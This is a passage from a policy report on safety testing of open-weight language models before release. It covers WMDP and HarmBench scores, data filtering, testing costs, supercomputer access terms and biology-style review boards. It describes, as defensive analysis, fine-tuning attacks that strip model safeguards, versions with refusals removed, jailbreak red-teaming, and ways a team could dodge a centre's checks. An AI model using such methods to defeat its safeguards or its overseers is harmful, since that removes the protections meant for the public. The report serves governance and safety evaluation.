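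The table compares the five releases. The Apertus 1.5 team produced all the WMDP and HarmBench scores by running the same tests on its own models and on Olmo 3 7B. A higher WMDP score means more hazardous knowledge, and a higher HarmBench score means more attacks succeeded.

| Release | Dangerous abilities | Safeguards and bias | Tests on altered versions | Published with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
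| BLOOM, 2022 | None reported | Social bias | None known | Code, licence with 13 use restrictions |
| Apertus 1.0 70B, 2025 | WMDP 54.9% | Toxicity, scored by another AI model; HarmBench 31.9% | None known | Data pipeline, code, checkpoints, charter of principles |
| Olmo 3 7B, 2025 | WMDP 49.8% | HarmBench 21.0% | None known | Data, code, every checkpoint |
| INTELLECT-3, 2025 | None listed | None listed | None listed | Training software, tasks, benchmark code |
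| Apertus 1.5 70B, 2026 | WMDP 56.7%; manual review | HarmBench 29.1%; toxicity, bias, image-based attacks, excessive refusal | Copies with refusals removed, also given to outsiders | Data, code, checkpoints; review report on request |

Meta's older Llama 3.3 70B scored 57.1% on the same WMDP questions, so Apertus 1.5 probably adds little hazardous knowledge to what anyone could already download. The manual review is harder to judge from outside because readers have to ask for the results, and the team kept its criteria private to avoid helping attackers. Removing refusals shows only what the model already knows, so a test like OpenAI's, which trains the model further in a dangerous field, might have found more.

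### Filtering hazardous text before training

A developer can also make later tests easier to pass by keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute tried this for biology in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text, using the full text for some models and a filtered version for others.

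The filter had two stages. A program first searched for 6,178 technical terms, mostly from virology and related fields, and kept any document that contained fewer than two of them. This step cleared more than 90% of documents and took very little computation. A small language model, trained on examples labelled by experts, then checked the rest and removed those it classified as hazardous. In the strictest version, the team skipped the second stage and removed every document the word list had caught, about 8% to 9% of the text.

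Filtering made little difference to the models' general abilities. On the WMDP biology questions that other models couldn't guess from the answer choices alone, the unfiltered model scored 43% and the filtered ones 34% to 35%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The filtered models also withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of biology papers, while earlier protections had failed within several hundred steps.

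The full two-stage filter took 0.83% of the compute used to train one model. For a bigger model the share should be smaller still, because the cost of filtering depends on the amount of text and not on the size of the model. Running the filter over 500 billion tokens took 6.9 × 10^19 FLOP. Apertus read 15 trillion tokens, 30 times as many, so the same filter would have taken about

30 × (6.9 × 10^19) ≈ 2.1 × 10^21 FLOP

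or 0.03% of the compute used to train Apertus.

The method has important limits:

- A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in front of it, for example through a web search. A further kind of safety training helped with this, but none of the defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied documents together.
- The models were small, had no training as chatbots and answered only simple test questions, so the result may not hold for a frontier-scale model.
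- Filtering removed knowledge. Other researchers who filtered out toxic text found that it didn't reliably make models behave better.
- The filter worked on English text. Apertus trained on more than 1,000 languages, and its team would need word lists and labelled examples in many of them.

O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 training steps is not many, because an attacker who can run a hundred steps can run thousands. They expect the attacker's main obstacle to be getting good training data.

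OpenAI's results were less encouraging. It roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training, and Wallace and colleagues found no clear effect on the model's biology scores. Halving is much weaker than removing nearly everything, which may explain the difference. Casper and colleagues note that developers seldom publish how much they filtered, so nobody can settle the question by comparing models.

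Filtering also has to happen before the main training run. The Apertus team built version 1.5 by continuing to train version 1.0, and a project that does this inherits whatever the earlier model learned.

### What testing costs

**Computing.** The fine-tuning attacks in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, or 34 chip-hours. At Macrocosmos's estimate of $50 an hour for eight newer chips, or about $6 per chip-hour, the attacks would cost roughly $200. On a model with 70 billion parameters, they would cost about ten times as much, or $2,000. A project with a supercomputer grant could easily cover that, since CSCS allocated 9 million chip-hours to the Apertus 1.5 project.

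Running an existing hacking test is also cheap. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run on the UK institute's hardest network cost $168, not counting the cost of building the network. Training new models to study safeguards costs much more. EleutherAI's contract for the *Deep Ignorance* training runs came to $476,000.

**Expert staff.** Published reports include little about salaries, but OpenAI's account of one biology test shows how much skilled work it required. Scientists with doctorates wrote up more than 100 laboratory procedures they had used and couldn't find online, with three questions on each. After checking, OpenAI kept 52 procedures. Twelve more experts then each answered one question per procedure, to set a human score for comparison. If each answer took 20 minutes, that last step alone took about 200 hours, or $20,000 at $100 an hour.

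The WMDP questions and datasets cost more than $200,000 to make, and they are only a harmless proxy. Material closer to a real weapon would cost more, and its owners couldn't safely publish it, so a university would have to persuade them to run the tests or to trust its staff with the material.

**Elicitation** is the work of getting a model to perform at its best, through extra training, better tools or repeated attempts. It can cost more than the rest of the testing combined. Prime Intellect's two months of fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and trial runs on 512 chips give an idea of what OpenAI's hypothetical attacker could afford. That work comes to about 740,000 chip-hours, or $1.5 million to $4.4 million at $2 to $6 per chip-hour. It would have taken about 8% of the Apertus 1.5 computing allocation, so a consortium with a large grant could do this if it planned for it early, but a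 collective that had used all its computing time on training could not.

### Getting it done without money

**Open test suites.** WMDP, HarmBench and public hacking puzzles are free apart from the cost of computing. They are much better at ruling danger out than at confirming it. Wallace and colleagues point out that a low score on their hacking tests is strong evidence that a model lacks skills it would need to be dangerous, although a high score doesn't prove that it is dangerous. A project whose model fails easy tests, even with refusals removed, has a good reason to release it.

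Models can pass the multiple-choice tests without knowing the subject. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, and that three models got 32% of the questions right without seeing the question. A project should use the harder subset that O'Brien and colleagues published and, if the model has web access, block websites that carry the answers.

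**Public evaluators.** Governments have test material and staff that an unfunded project can't afford, but it is unclear whether they would test a university's model on request. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does this testing. According to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to give the government versions of their models with few or no guardrails before releasing them, and Anthropic and OpenAI made similar agreements in 2024. A university could ask for the same arrangement as these large companies, but the federal review scheme that officials finished in August leaves out open-weight models.

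In June 2026 the Trump administration told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while officials carried out the president's executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. CAISI was expected to keep testing models internally, so it could still help a university. But small projects have lost a free source of scores to compare their own models against, like those CAISI had published for the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro and other models. While the pause lasts, a university whose model did well in a CAISI test might also have no public report to point to.

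The UK institute worked closely with a nonprofit on *Deep Ignorance*, and seven of the paper's ten writers belong to the institute. But that was joint research, and projects can't order it as a service. In the EU, a provider could use its informal contact with the AI Office during training to ask which tests the Office expects, but it would still have to run them.

Projects could share the cost of testing, since most of the expense is in creating tests and rerunning them costs little. If ten projects split the cost of a test set like WMDP, each would pay about $20,000 instead of $200,000. A pool could also employ a few biologists and security specialists year-round, which no single university project needs. *Deep Ignorance* combined resources in a similar way, using chips donated by CoreWeave, staff from the UK institute and time on Isambard, a British public supercomputer.

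The practical difficulties are keeping the hazardous questions secret, deciding whose model to test first when two releases coincide, and staying independent of the projects that pay for the testing. A nonprofit such as SecureBio, which already tests models for companies, would be a better choice to run the biology tests than a consortium of developers.

Volunteers could red-team models well, especially in languages that professional testers don't speak, and BigScience had more than a thousand participants to draw on. Manual testing also finds faults that benchmarks miss. Users of the first version of Apertus told its team that the model broke down in long conversations, particularly when people switched languages. The team also found by hand that version 1.5 sometimes claimed another company had made it.

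A collective that lets anyone join shouldn't open tests of whether a model can help build weapons to all its volunteers, because the testing instructions are themselves dangerous and it can't vet everyone who would read them. It could reserve these tests for a few members whose universities already clear them to handle sensitive biology, and let everyone else work on jailbreaks and misleading answers. Volunteers could attack a hosted version of the model, so they wouldn't hold a copy they could leak.

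**Relying on tests of a similar model.** OpenAI relied on earlier tests when it fine-tuned gpt-oss to make a second model, which classifies content according to rules that the user writes. In its *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard*, OpenAI reasoned that the worst-case results for gpt-oss also covered the new model, because the extra training had included no new biology or cybersecurity data.

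The argument suits a hobbyist who tunes a tested model to write poetry. It wouldn't have worked for INTELLECT-3, even if the base model's developer had tested that model thoroughly, because Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3 heavily on coding and software engineering, which are close to hacking. A project that trains a model from scratch can argue only that its model is no more capable than a tested one, and it needs its own biology and hacking scores to show that. It should also compare versions of both models that no longer refuse requests, because otherwise the model with stricter refusals will look less capable than it is.

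**Staged release.** A project can let a small group use the model before publishing the weights. The simplest way is to run it on a server the project controls, so the project can watch for misuse and switch the model off. Someone has to pay for the server, although a supercomputing centre might provide it for a few weeks. Apertus 1.5 requires users to accept an acceptable use policy before downloading the model. This lets the team send users updates, but it isn't a staged release, because anyone who accepts gets a permanent copy.

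More elaborate methods keep part of the model on the developer's computers, or encrypt it so that users can't run it on their own. Casper and colleagues consider these methods unproven. Attackers can often reconstruct a small hidden part of a model, and the encryption methods work in practice only for models with tens of millions of parameters, about a thousandth the size of Apertus.

Staging also conflicts with how some open projects work. Marin shares its models while they are still training, so outsiders may already have a nearly finished version when the tests begin. Such a project could keep publishing its data, code and test scores, and hold back the weights from the last part of the run until the tests are done. A network like the one that trained Covenant-72B can't hold back weights, because each participant needs the current ones to continue training. Its validators would have to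 run open test suites automatically during the run, and the participants would have to agree in advance on the score at which they would all stop training.

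## Could public supercomputing centres require testing?

A team that wants to train a model on a public supercomputer must compete with other applicants for access and accept the centre's terms of use, and the centre can stop its job. Because those terms are a contract, a centre could add a testing requirement to them without any new law. Centres can readily notice a very large run and insist on a testing plan, but they are poorly placed to judge whether a model is dangerous.

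### How a team gets a large allocation

**Isambard-AI**, at the University of Bristol, has 5,448 NVIDIA GH200 chips, according to *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*. Britain's public research funder, UKRI, hands out time on it through several routes. Two of them stop at 10,000 and 20,000 GPU-hours, as Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* sets out. The third, described in UKRI's *AI open access call* (2026), offered each project between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU-hours, but no money. It worked like this:

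1. The team submitted an online form and written answers to scored questions by 17 July.
2. UKRI checked that the team was eligible and the project fitted the call, which covered AI for science.
3. Other applicants scored the proposal, and the team scored up to five of theirs.
4. UKRI sorted proposals into three tiers and used a partial lottery where there weren't enough hours.
5. UKRI and a government department made the final choice, and projects could start from 24 August.

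**Jean Zay**, the French machine that trained BLOOM, has a longer procedure. Under GENCI's 2023 *Modalités d'accès*, a project that needs more than 50,000 GPU-hours, counted as hours on an older type of chip, applies in one of two rounds a year. Specialists in the field and the computing centre assess its scientific and technical quality. An evaluation committee then proposes a number of hours, and an allocation committee chaired by GENCI's chief executive decides. The centre approves each user's account separately and may first consult the research ministry's defence and security official.

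**EuroHPC** is the EU's joint programme for buying and sharing supercomputers. Its governing body, the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), controls 35% to 50% of the time on the machines, and national centres run them, according to EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems*. In the AI call that EuroHPC JU (2024) describes, the host centre checks whether a proposal is technically feasible, and two independent experts score its excellence, its innovation and impact, and its implementation. A proposal needs at least 3 out of 5 on each criterion and 10 in total. Proposals that pass get time in the order they arrived.

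Researchers can also use EuroHPC's AI Factories, support centres built around machines suited to AI. The scientific route, set out in EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025), gives six-month allocations, and its next cut-off is 11 December. Under EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Policy* (2025), review for this route takes one month, and research projects that already have EU funding skip the review. The "extreme scale" route, for the largest requests, takes six months to review.

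Elsewhere, the body that could require testing may be less independent of the developer or harder to identify. CSCS, which runs the Alps supercomputer, belongs to ETH Zurich, one of the universities behind the Apertus model. The US National AI Research Resource, a pilot that began in 2024, allocates time on computers that federal agencies and companies own and run.

### What users must agree to now

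The table compares the conditions in Bristol's main terms, GENCI's access rules and the EuroHPC call documents.

| Subject | Isambard-AI | Jean Zay | EuroHPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | No illegal or immoral use, no malicious software | Use must match the application | No military use of results |
| Ethics | One of four scored criteria in the 2026 call | "Responsible" use, in a charter for projects that CNRS supports | Calls focus on "ethical" AI, but it isn't one of the three criteria |
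| EU AI Act | Users must comply "where relevant" | No condition | No condition in the 2024 call details |
| Publication | Results must be freely available | Results must be published | Final report, which EuroHPC may publish |
| Testing a model before release | No condition | No condition | No condition in the 2024 call details |

The French charter, CNRS's *Charte engagement PNRIA 2026* (2026), covers AI projects that get help from CNRS engineers. EuroHPC's call details refer applicants to a separate access policy and terms of reference, which can add conditions.

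The University of Bristol's *Access Terms* come closest to a testing rule, because a user who broke the AI Act would also break their contract with the university. But Bristol takes no responsibility for checking compliance, and the Act requires no testing until a model's training compute passes 10^25 FLOP.

A duty to publish could conflict with a testing condition. Bristol's users must make all their results freely available, which could be read to include model weights. If a team's model failed its tests, the team would have a reason to withhold it, but its contract would seem to forbid that. GENCI's rule is easier to satisfy, since a paper about the model would probably count as publication. Any testing condition should include an exception to the publication duty for models that a team withholds on safety grounds.

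### Why a centre would see the run coming

A chip that does 3.5 × 10^14 useful operations a second would need this long to reach the EU threshold:

10^25 ÷ (3.5 × 10^14) ≈ 2.9 × 10^10 chip-seconds ≈ 8 million chip-hours

The rate is about 35% of the peak speed of NVIDIA's H100. The calculation assumes that every chip runs continuously, and it excludes experiments and failed runs. As a rough check, Apertus's main run took about 6 million GPU-hours for 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP, or 3.1 × 10^14 FLOP per second per chip. The team estimates that repeating the run would take 90 days on 4,096 chips, which implies only 2.1 × 10^14. At that rate, the total would rise to about 13 million chip-hours.

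The table shows how long a run of 8 million chip-hours would occupy whole machines, if all the chips ran at the assumed speed.

| Machine | Chips | Days to reach 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Jean Zay, newest partition | 1,456 | 227 |
| Isambard-AI | 5,448 | 61 |
| Alps | about 10,000 | 33 |
| Largest planned AI Factories | about 25,000 | 13 |

Nobody could hide a run that large among ordinary projects. The whole UKRI call offered about 8 million GPU-hours, enough for one such run, and its limit of 1.4 million per project would cover about 18% of it. On Leonardo, an Italian machine with four chips per node, EuroHPC's 2024 AI call gave each project 50,000 node-hours, or 200,000 chip-hours. In France, the company LightOn used 800,000 H100-hours to train its Scribe model, according to GENCI's *2025, année charnière pour l'Intelligence artificielle au service de la science*. At the assumed speed,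 that is at most a tenth of the EU threshold.

A frontier-scale run would therefore need an exceptional grant. At least one centre, CSCS, has already made a grant of that size, allocating 9 million chip-hours to the Apertus 1.5 project. Such a grant also covers experiments and evaluation, so it is only an upper limit on the training compute.

The size of a grant can also understate a model's total training compute when a team starts from an existing model. The 70-billion-parameter Apertus needs only another 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to reach the EU threshold, or about 2.6 million chip-hours. A centre should therefore ask which weights the team is starting from and how much compute went into them. It should also ask about time on other machines, because a project could combine hours from EuroHPC with hours from a national programme, and neither body would know the total unless the project declared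 it.

Fine-tuning would go unnoticed. The hobbyist's run on a billion tokens described earlier would take about 330 chip-hours, which fits into the smallest grants.

### What a centre could do

The easiest step would be to ask applicants for a test plan stating which tests they will run, who will run them, how many hours they have set aside and who can stop the release. UKRI already scores applicants on how they will manage ethical questions, so it would need to add only one question to its form. The centres also have the legal power to ask for a plan. CINECA (2024), the Italian centre that runs Leonardo, reserves the right to make any reasonable change to its user policy at any time, and users who object can leave. Bristol can revise its terms to reflect regulatory changes if it acts in good faith.

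Centres have some power to enforce promises made in applications. GENCI's rules tie the use of the machine to the objectives in the application. If the use departs from them, the centre suspends access and the user has five working days to explain. GENCI can then freeze the account for a month or cancel the allocation. These penalties have little effect once the hours are spent. Both GENCI and EuroHPC JU can refuse further time to a group that never files its final report, and they could treat missing test results the same way. This would matter to a university that expects to apply again, but not to a volunteer collective that had already disbanded.

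**The centre could hold back some hours.** UKRI has already done this under its *AIRR Innovator route*, where a team that hadn't used a smaller award before got its full hours only after a first month showed that its project was feasible. The centre couldn't hold back many hours until the finished model was tested, because that model doesn't exist until the team has used nearly all of them. It could instead keep back the last tenth, about 800,000 chip-hours, until the team had tested the model as it stood at that point. The last tenth of pretraining is unlikely to change the model's abilities much, but the fine-tuning that follows can, so the team would need to test again before release. A determined team could also avoid the centre's test by finishing on rented chips for $1.6 million to $4.8 million, at the $2 to $6 per chip-hour used earlier.

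A centre could run the tests itself. It has the computers, and its engineers could run public test suites such as WMDP on a finished model. Serious biology or hacking tests need specialists, and some of the material is secret. Bristol's terms for Isambard-AI bar work above the lowest level of British government classification, so evaluators couldn't run more highly classified tests there. A centre that passed a model might also take on some responsibility for any harm it later caused. Bristol currently limits most of its liability to £1,000 and makes users cover claims by third parties, so it would probably be reluctant to accept that responsibility.

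A centre that received a request for 8 million chip-hours could notify a regulator, which takes almost no staff time. Bristol's terms already let it share project details with UKRI and the government. GENCI publishes the name of each project that gets time, its leader and the hours it received on each machine, so the Commission could spot a French run of this size in the list. The Commission also sits on EuroHPC JU's governing board. Under the AI Act the duty to notify would still fall on the provider, but a message from the centre would be useful when a consortium hadn't worked out who its provider was.

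### Do large academic runs need public machines?

BLOOM and Apertus were trained at public supercomputing centres, but Marin, EleutherAI and Covenant AI got their chips elsewhere. A testing requirement at public centres would have covered Apertus, the largest noncommercial model with published figures, but missed most of the others.

Critics can argue that a testing requirement would push more projects away from public centres, but cost limits how many could leave. Eight million chip-hours would cost $16 million to $48 million on a commercial cloud, which is out of reach for most university groups, though not for Ai2 with its $152 million award. Free computing time is worth much more to a team than the cost of testing. Centres don't lack applicants either. GENCI reports that demand for Jean Zay reached about five times supply in 2025.

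Moving to another public centre to avoid testing is easier than paying for cloud computing. If Jean Zay alone required tests, a French team could apply to EuroHPC, where GENCI already directs its largest projects. A testing requirement shared across EuroHPC would remove much of that option. National centres can go further, since CINECA's *EuroHPC Projects* says they may add their own eligibility restrictions.

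A testing requirement at public centres would not cover decentralized training on machines the contributors own. Project Tapestry is a harder case, because each partner could train its part on a public supercomputer in its own country, and no centre would see more than a fraction of the total compute. Asking every applicant to report the compute of the whole joint project would deal with that. Lending public chips to a network like the one behind Covenant-72B without declaring it would already breach Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Acceptable Use Policy*, which allows people to use their accounts only for the approved project.

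### Can a centre judge the results?

A public supercomputing centre could not require testing on its own. Centres employ engineers who keep the machines running and help scientists adapt their code. The outside reviewers are experts in the applicants' fields, and in the UKRI call they were competing applicants, who shouldn't be reading about how close a model comes to helping with a weapon. Casper and colleagues also found that there is no agreed standard for testing open-weight models, so a centre couldn't simply compare a score with a pass mark.

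A centre could still check some things without a biologist. It could ask whether the team had tested a version with the refusals removed, whether anyone outside the project took part and whether a named person had approved the release. This would catch projects that did no testing, which is the more common failure on record so far. The centre would need a public evaluator or a nonprofit such as SecureBio to make the scientific judgement. Britain's arrangement would be the easiest to copy, because staff of the UK AI Security Institute have already worked on a study that used Isambard.

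CSCS, the centre that runs Alps, would also have a conflict of interest, because it helped release Apertus 1.5 and would be checking its own work.

### Do the weights stay within reach?

A public supercomputing centre could require testing only if the team agreed to it before training started. During the run the weights are on the centre's disks, and Bristol can halt a program or slow a data transfer to protect its legitimate interests, the machine or other users' work. It isn't clear that an untested model would count as a threat to any of these. Bristol also doesn't back up users' files and tells them to keep their own copies, so a careful team will copy its weights elsewhere throughout the run. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes, which a link of 10 gigabits a second would move in about two minutes.

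A centre could ask the team to keep its copies in a few named places and to publish nothing until testing ends. Marin publishes as it trains, so it would have to change how it works. The centre would also have to trust the team, since it would learn of a breach only when the weights appeared on a public hub.

### Academic freedom

The strongest objection to a hold on the weights is that the people who run a computer shouldn't decide what scientists may publish. Centres already choose which projects get free computing time and attach conditions to it. EuroHPC, for example, forbids military use of the results. But GENCI and Bristol require researchers to publish, and letting centres block publication would reverse that.

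The legal risk depends on what the centre requires. Requiring a test plan or a message to a regulator leaves the release decision with the researchers. A veto over release could be challenged under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, because most of these centres are public bodies. A fixed delay is easier to defend than a veto. The US government's voluntary scheme allows up to 30 days for tests before release. A centre could set a similar limit, after which the team could publish even if the evaluators had not finished.

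### Machines without settled terms

Writing a testing condition for a new machine is simpler than adding one to an old contract. New York's RAISE Act exempts Empire AI, a computing consortium of universities in the state with its machines at the University at Buffalo, so the consortium's own terms of use are the obvious place for a testing requirement. In California, SB 53 gives a consortium until 1 January 2027 to report on how to set up CalCompute, including how to decide which users and projects the cluster will support. The cluster will be built only if the legislature funds it.

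The EU's next machines will be much larger. EuroHPC JU took bids until 12 November for up to seven "AI Gigafactories" (*EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches AI Gigafactories call*, 2026). It will choose the winners early in 2027 and expects them to start work within 18 months. Even the largest AI Factories, with about 25,000 chips, could reach the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP in about 130 days at the assumed speed, so public machines of this size would bring that threshold within reach of a university consortium. The gigafactories will be open to researchers under their own access conditions. Before the first users sign up, EuroHPC JU could add a duty to declare any run above 10^25 FLOP to those conditions.

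## Dual-use research review as a model for university AI releases

Supercomputing centres can spot a very large training run but can't judge whether the model is dangerous. In biology, review boards make a similar judgement about dual-use research of concern, which is legitimate life science whose results someone could misuse to cause serious harm. American universities that take federal research money must check for such research, and the government can withdraw the money if they don't. No US rule extends this system to AI models, so a university that copied it would do so by choice.

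### The bird flu papers

In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison each made a version of the H5N1 bird flu virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from one person to another. Both teams wanted to learn whether it could start to spread easily between people.

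Fouchier's and Kawaoka's papers were with *Science* and *Nature* when the US government asked a panel of outside advisers, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, to review them. In December 2011 the board recommended publishing the conclusions without the mutations and methods. Officials hoped to send the missing details privately to scientists who needed them, but never found a workable way. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised versions and reversed its recommendation, unanimously on Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 on Fouchier's. The journals published both in full.

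*United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research*, dated 28 March 2012, introduced regular review of federally funded work with certain dangerous pathogens and toxins. Later policies moved part of the review into universities and added checks on pathogens that could cause a pandemic. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* traces these rules to the 2012 publications and points out ambiguities in them. In Senate testimony, Parker (2024) starts the history earlier, with the 2004 report *Biotechnology in the Age of Terrorism*.

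### The 2024 policy, step by step

In May 2024 the White House merged the older rules into the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024). It was to work like this:

1. **Self-assessment.** The lead researcher checks whether the project uses a pathogen or toxin that the policy covers and could produce one of its listed outcomes, such as a virus that spreads more easily or resists treatment. Category 1 is for listed dangerous agents, and Category 2 for pathogens that could cause a pandemic and that the work would make more dangerous.
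2. **Institutional review.** If the answer may be yes, the researcher takes the project to the university's institutional review entity, a committee that confirms or corrects the assessment and weighs the risks against the benefits.
3. **The funding agency.** The university reports the result to the agency that would pay for the work. Category 2 proposals also go to a review by the whole government department.
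4. **The mitigation plan.** The researcher and the committee write a plan, which might change the experiments, tighten containment or set out how the team will communicate its results. Once the agency approves the plan, it becomes a condition of the grant.
5. **The penalty.** A university that breaks the rules can lose the grant and its other federal life science funding.

The policy only encouraged universities to oversee computational models that could directly help someone design a dangerous pathogen or toxin. In January 2025, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, published its plan for applying the policy. *NIH's Implementation of the U.S. Government Policy on Dual Use Research* (West and Bohn, 2025) lists seven countries, including China, Russia and Iran, where neither category of research could receive federal money.

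### What replaced it

President Trump signed the executive order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* on 5 May 2025, the day before the federal dual-use research policy was due to take effect. Universities had already prepared for the policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace it, and NIH and other funders paused projects in the meantime.

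The replacement came on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways and could seriously harm society. Research that might have such a result can still be funded after a review. Researchers must attest in writing whether their project falls into either group, and a university committee of at least five people with no stake in the work does the first risk-benefit analysis. A single federal body then reviews every such project being considered for funding, ideally within 90 days. It may also audit up to a quarter of the declarations in which researchers reported nothing to review.

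Researchers and universities that break the rules can lose their grants and become ineligible for federal life science funding for up to five years. New grant terms also make compliance "material" to the government's decision to pay, so a university that falsely certifies compliance can be sued for fraud under the False Claims Act.

The ban does not cover purely computational research, even when software designs new biological agents, unless a country or organisation of concern takes part. The policy applies once a project plans to make the designed organism. A White House group will monitor AI in biology, but the policy does not prohibit funding for biological research that uses AI, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). A university could therefore train a model that is good at designing viruses and publish its weights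 without breaking this policy.

The new system is still unfinished. One section of the policy gave funding agencies until 17 November to issue guidance, but another gives them until mid-January 2027, when universities must also have their committees ready. In mid-November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a page that tracks rule changes, still had the policy on its watchlist and advised institutions to keep checking for agency guidance. Work that NIH has identified as potentially dangerous stays paused until the agency sets its own requirements, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

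### The same steps for a model release

The biology column below follows the 2026 policy. The last column is a possible university version, which no institution is known to run.

| Step | Biology | A model release |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | The lead researcher, with a university official certifying the application | The head of the training project, with an official of the institution that will be the provider |
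| What triggers review | Research that could have one of seven outcomes and do serious harm | Planned compute above a set level, or a worrying score on a capability test |
| Who reviews first | A university committee of at least five | A release board with biology, security and machine learning specialists |
| Who reviews next | One federal body, in about 90 days | A public evaluator, if it agrees |
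| What reviewers can ask for | Changed experiments, tighter security, early notice to journals | More tests, a delay, staged access or no release |
| If danger appears midway | Stop and report, within 24 hours in the most serious cases | Pause training and test the latest version |
| Penalty | Loss of grants, for up to five years | Loss of grants, computing time or access to the university's release account |
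| Appeal | None named | A panel from other universities |

The mildest order a review board could give is a delay. A 90-day review would last as long as the Apertus team expects a repeat of its main training run to take, but a board could start by testing intermediate versions and finish soon after training ends. It could also allow staged access on the university's own servers while the tests continue. If the results were bad enough, the board could let the team publish its paper, data and scores but not the weights.

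A biology committee sends its analysis to the funding agency, which makes the final decision after hearing from the federal reviewers. A university release board would have no such agency to decide unless a funder agreed to take that role, so the university would have to write the board's powers into its employment rules and control the disks and accounts that hold the weights.

Appeals matter more for models than for biology grants, because a veto would block publication of finished work. The policy names no appeal route for a researcher who disagrees with the reviewers. The bird flu teams got something like an appeal when the board reconsidered their revised papers. The home university is a poor judge of appeals because it wants the prestige of the release and fears blame for an accident. Appeals could instead go to a panel from other universities, which would have less at stake and would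 work to a deadline.

### What is known about how review performs in biology

There is more published criticism of biology review than measurement of it. *Strengthen oversight of risky research on pathogens*, a policy article written while the government was reviewing the 2012 and 2017 rules, found "substantial gaps" in them. The bird flu case also suggests that reviewers' verdicts aren't very stable, although the second vote followed new information as well as revised papers.

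The pause that began in 2025 is evidence that a broad definition covers the wrong research. According to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese-language report, about 40 American projects remain suspended. Roughly half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and can be treated, and some of the halted antibody work had no direct connection to a pathogen.

Self-assessment is the weakest step, because researchers who want a grant have a reason to answer no. In the EU's Horizon 2020 research programme, applicants filled in an ethics checklist, and two or more outside experts then completed their own checklists for proposals that went on to a full screening, as *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* describes. The American audits of negative declarations serve the same purpose. A release board could rerun a sample of a team's capability tests, which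 is easier than checking a virologist's prediction.

### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Universities already have a board that can stop research, the institutional review board (IRB), which protects people who take part in experiments. American IRBs grew out of the Belmont Report of 1979, a response to abuses such as the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. Under federal rules, IRBs should not consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", so they would normally have no reason to review a language model's effect on the public.

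Stanford set up its Ethics and Society Review in 2020 to fill this gap. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research*, describe how it worked with a university institute that funds AI projects:

1. Applicants wrote a statement with their proposal, setting out the risks to society and what they would do about them.
2. The institute picked the proposals it wanted to fund on scientific merit.
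3. At least two professors from different fields read each one and scored their concern from 1 to 5.
4. The panel met to discuss the hardest cases and either passed a proposal or sent comments back for a response, sometimes more than once.
5. The panel made its recommendation, and only then did the institute release the money. The institute kept the final decision.

In the first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It asked for a response from all six large projects and 10 of the 35 small ones, and eventually supported every project. By November 2024 it had reviewed more than 160 proposals, worth over $67 million, according to the university's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2024).

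One of the small projects would train models on satellite images. The researchers argued that authoritarian governments already had the data to build such tools for surveillance, so theirs would add little risk, and promised to keep to environmental uses. The panel replied that naming a possible misuse did nothing to prevent it. Applicants for a later project proposed an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals are toxic. They recognised that someone could use it to find poisons, and the panel pressed them for stronger safeguards. After consulting federal policymakers, companies and other scientists, the applicants decided that existing guidance was inadequate and returned to the panel, which began developing its own framework for misuse of AI in biomedicine.

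Of the researchers who answered a survey, 58% said the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again. The survey went only to the 35 small projects, and 23 replied. Bernstein and colleagues did not measure applicants' views beforehand, and a few had applied because of the review, so the respondents may have been unusually sympathetic. Nobody tested whether the finished research did less harm. The results show that academics will accept a review that delays their funding, at least if the review is friendly.

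This evidence is less useful for release decisions. The panel reviewed projects before work began, when their designs were still easy to change. It saw its role as coaching researchers, but its members tended to judge projects as if they were reviewing papers. Misuse came up in 61% of the institute's projects, but that category ranges from surveillance to disinformation, and the panel had no tests to run on a finished model.

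### Germany's advisory committees

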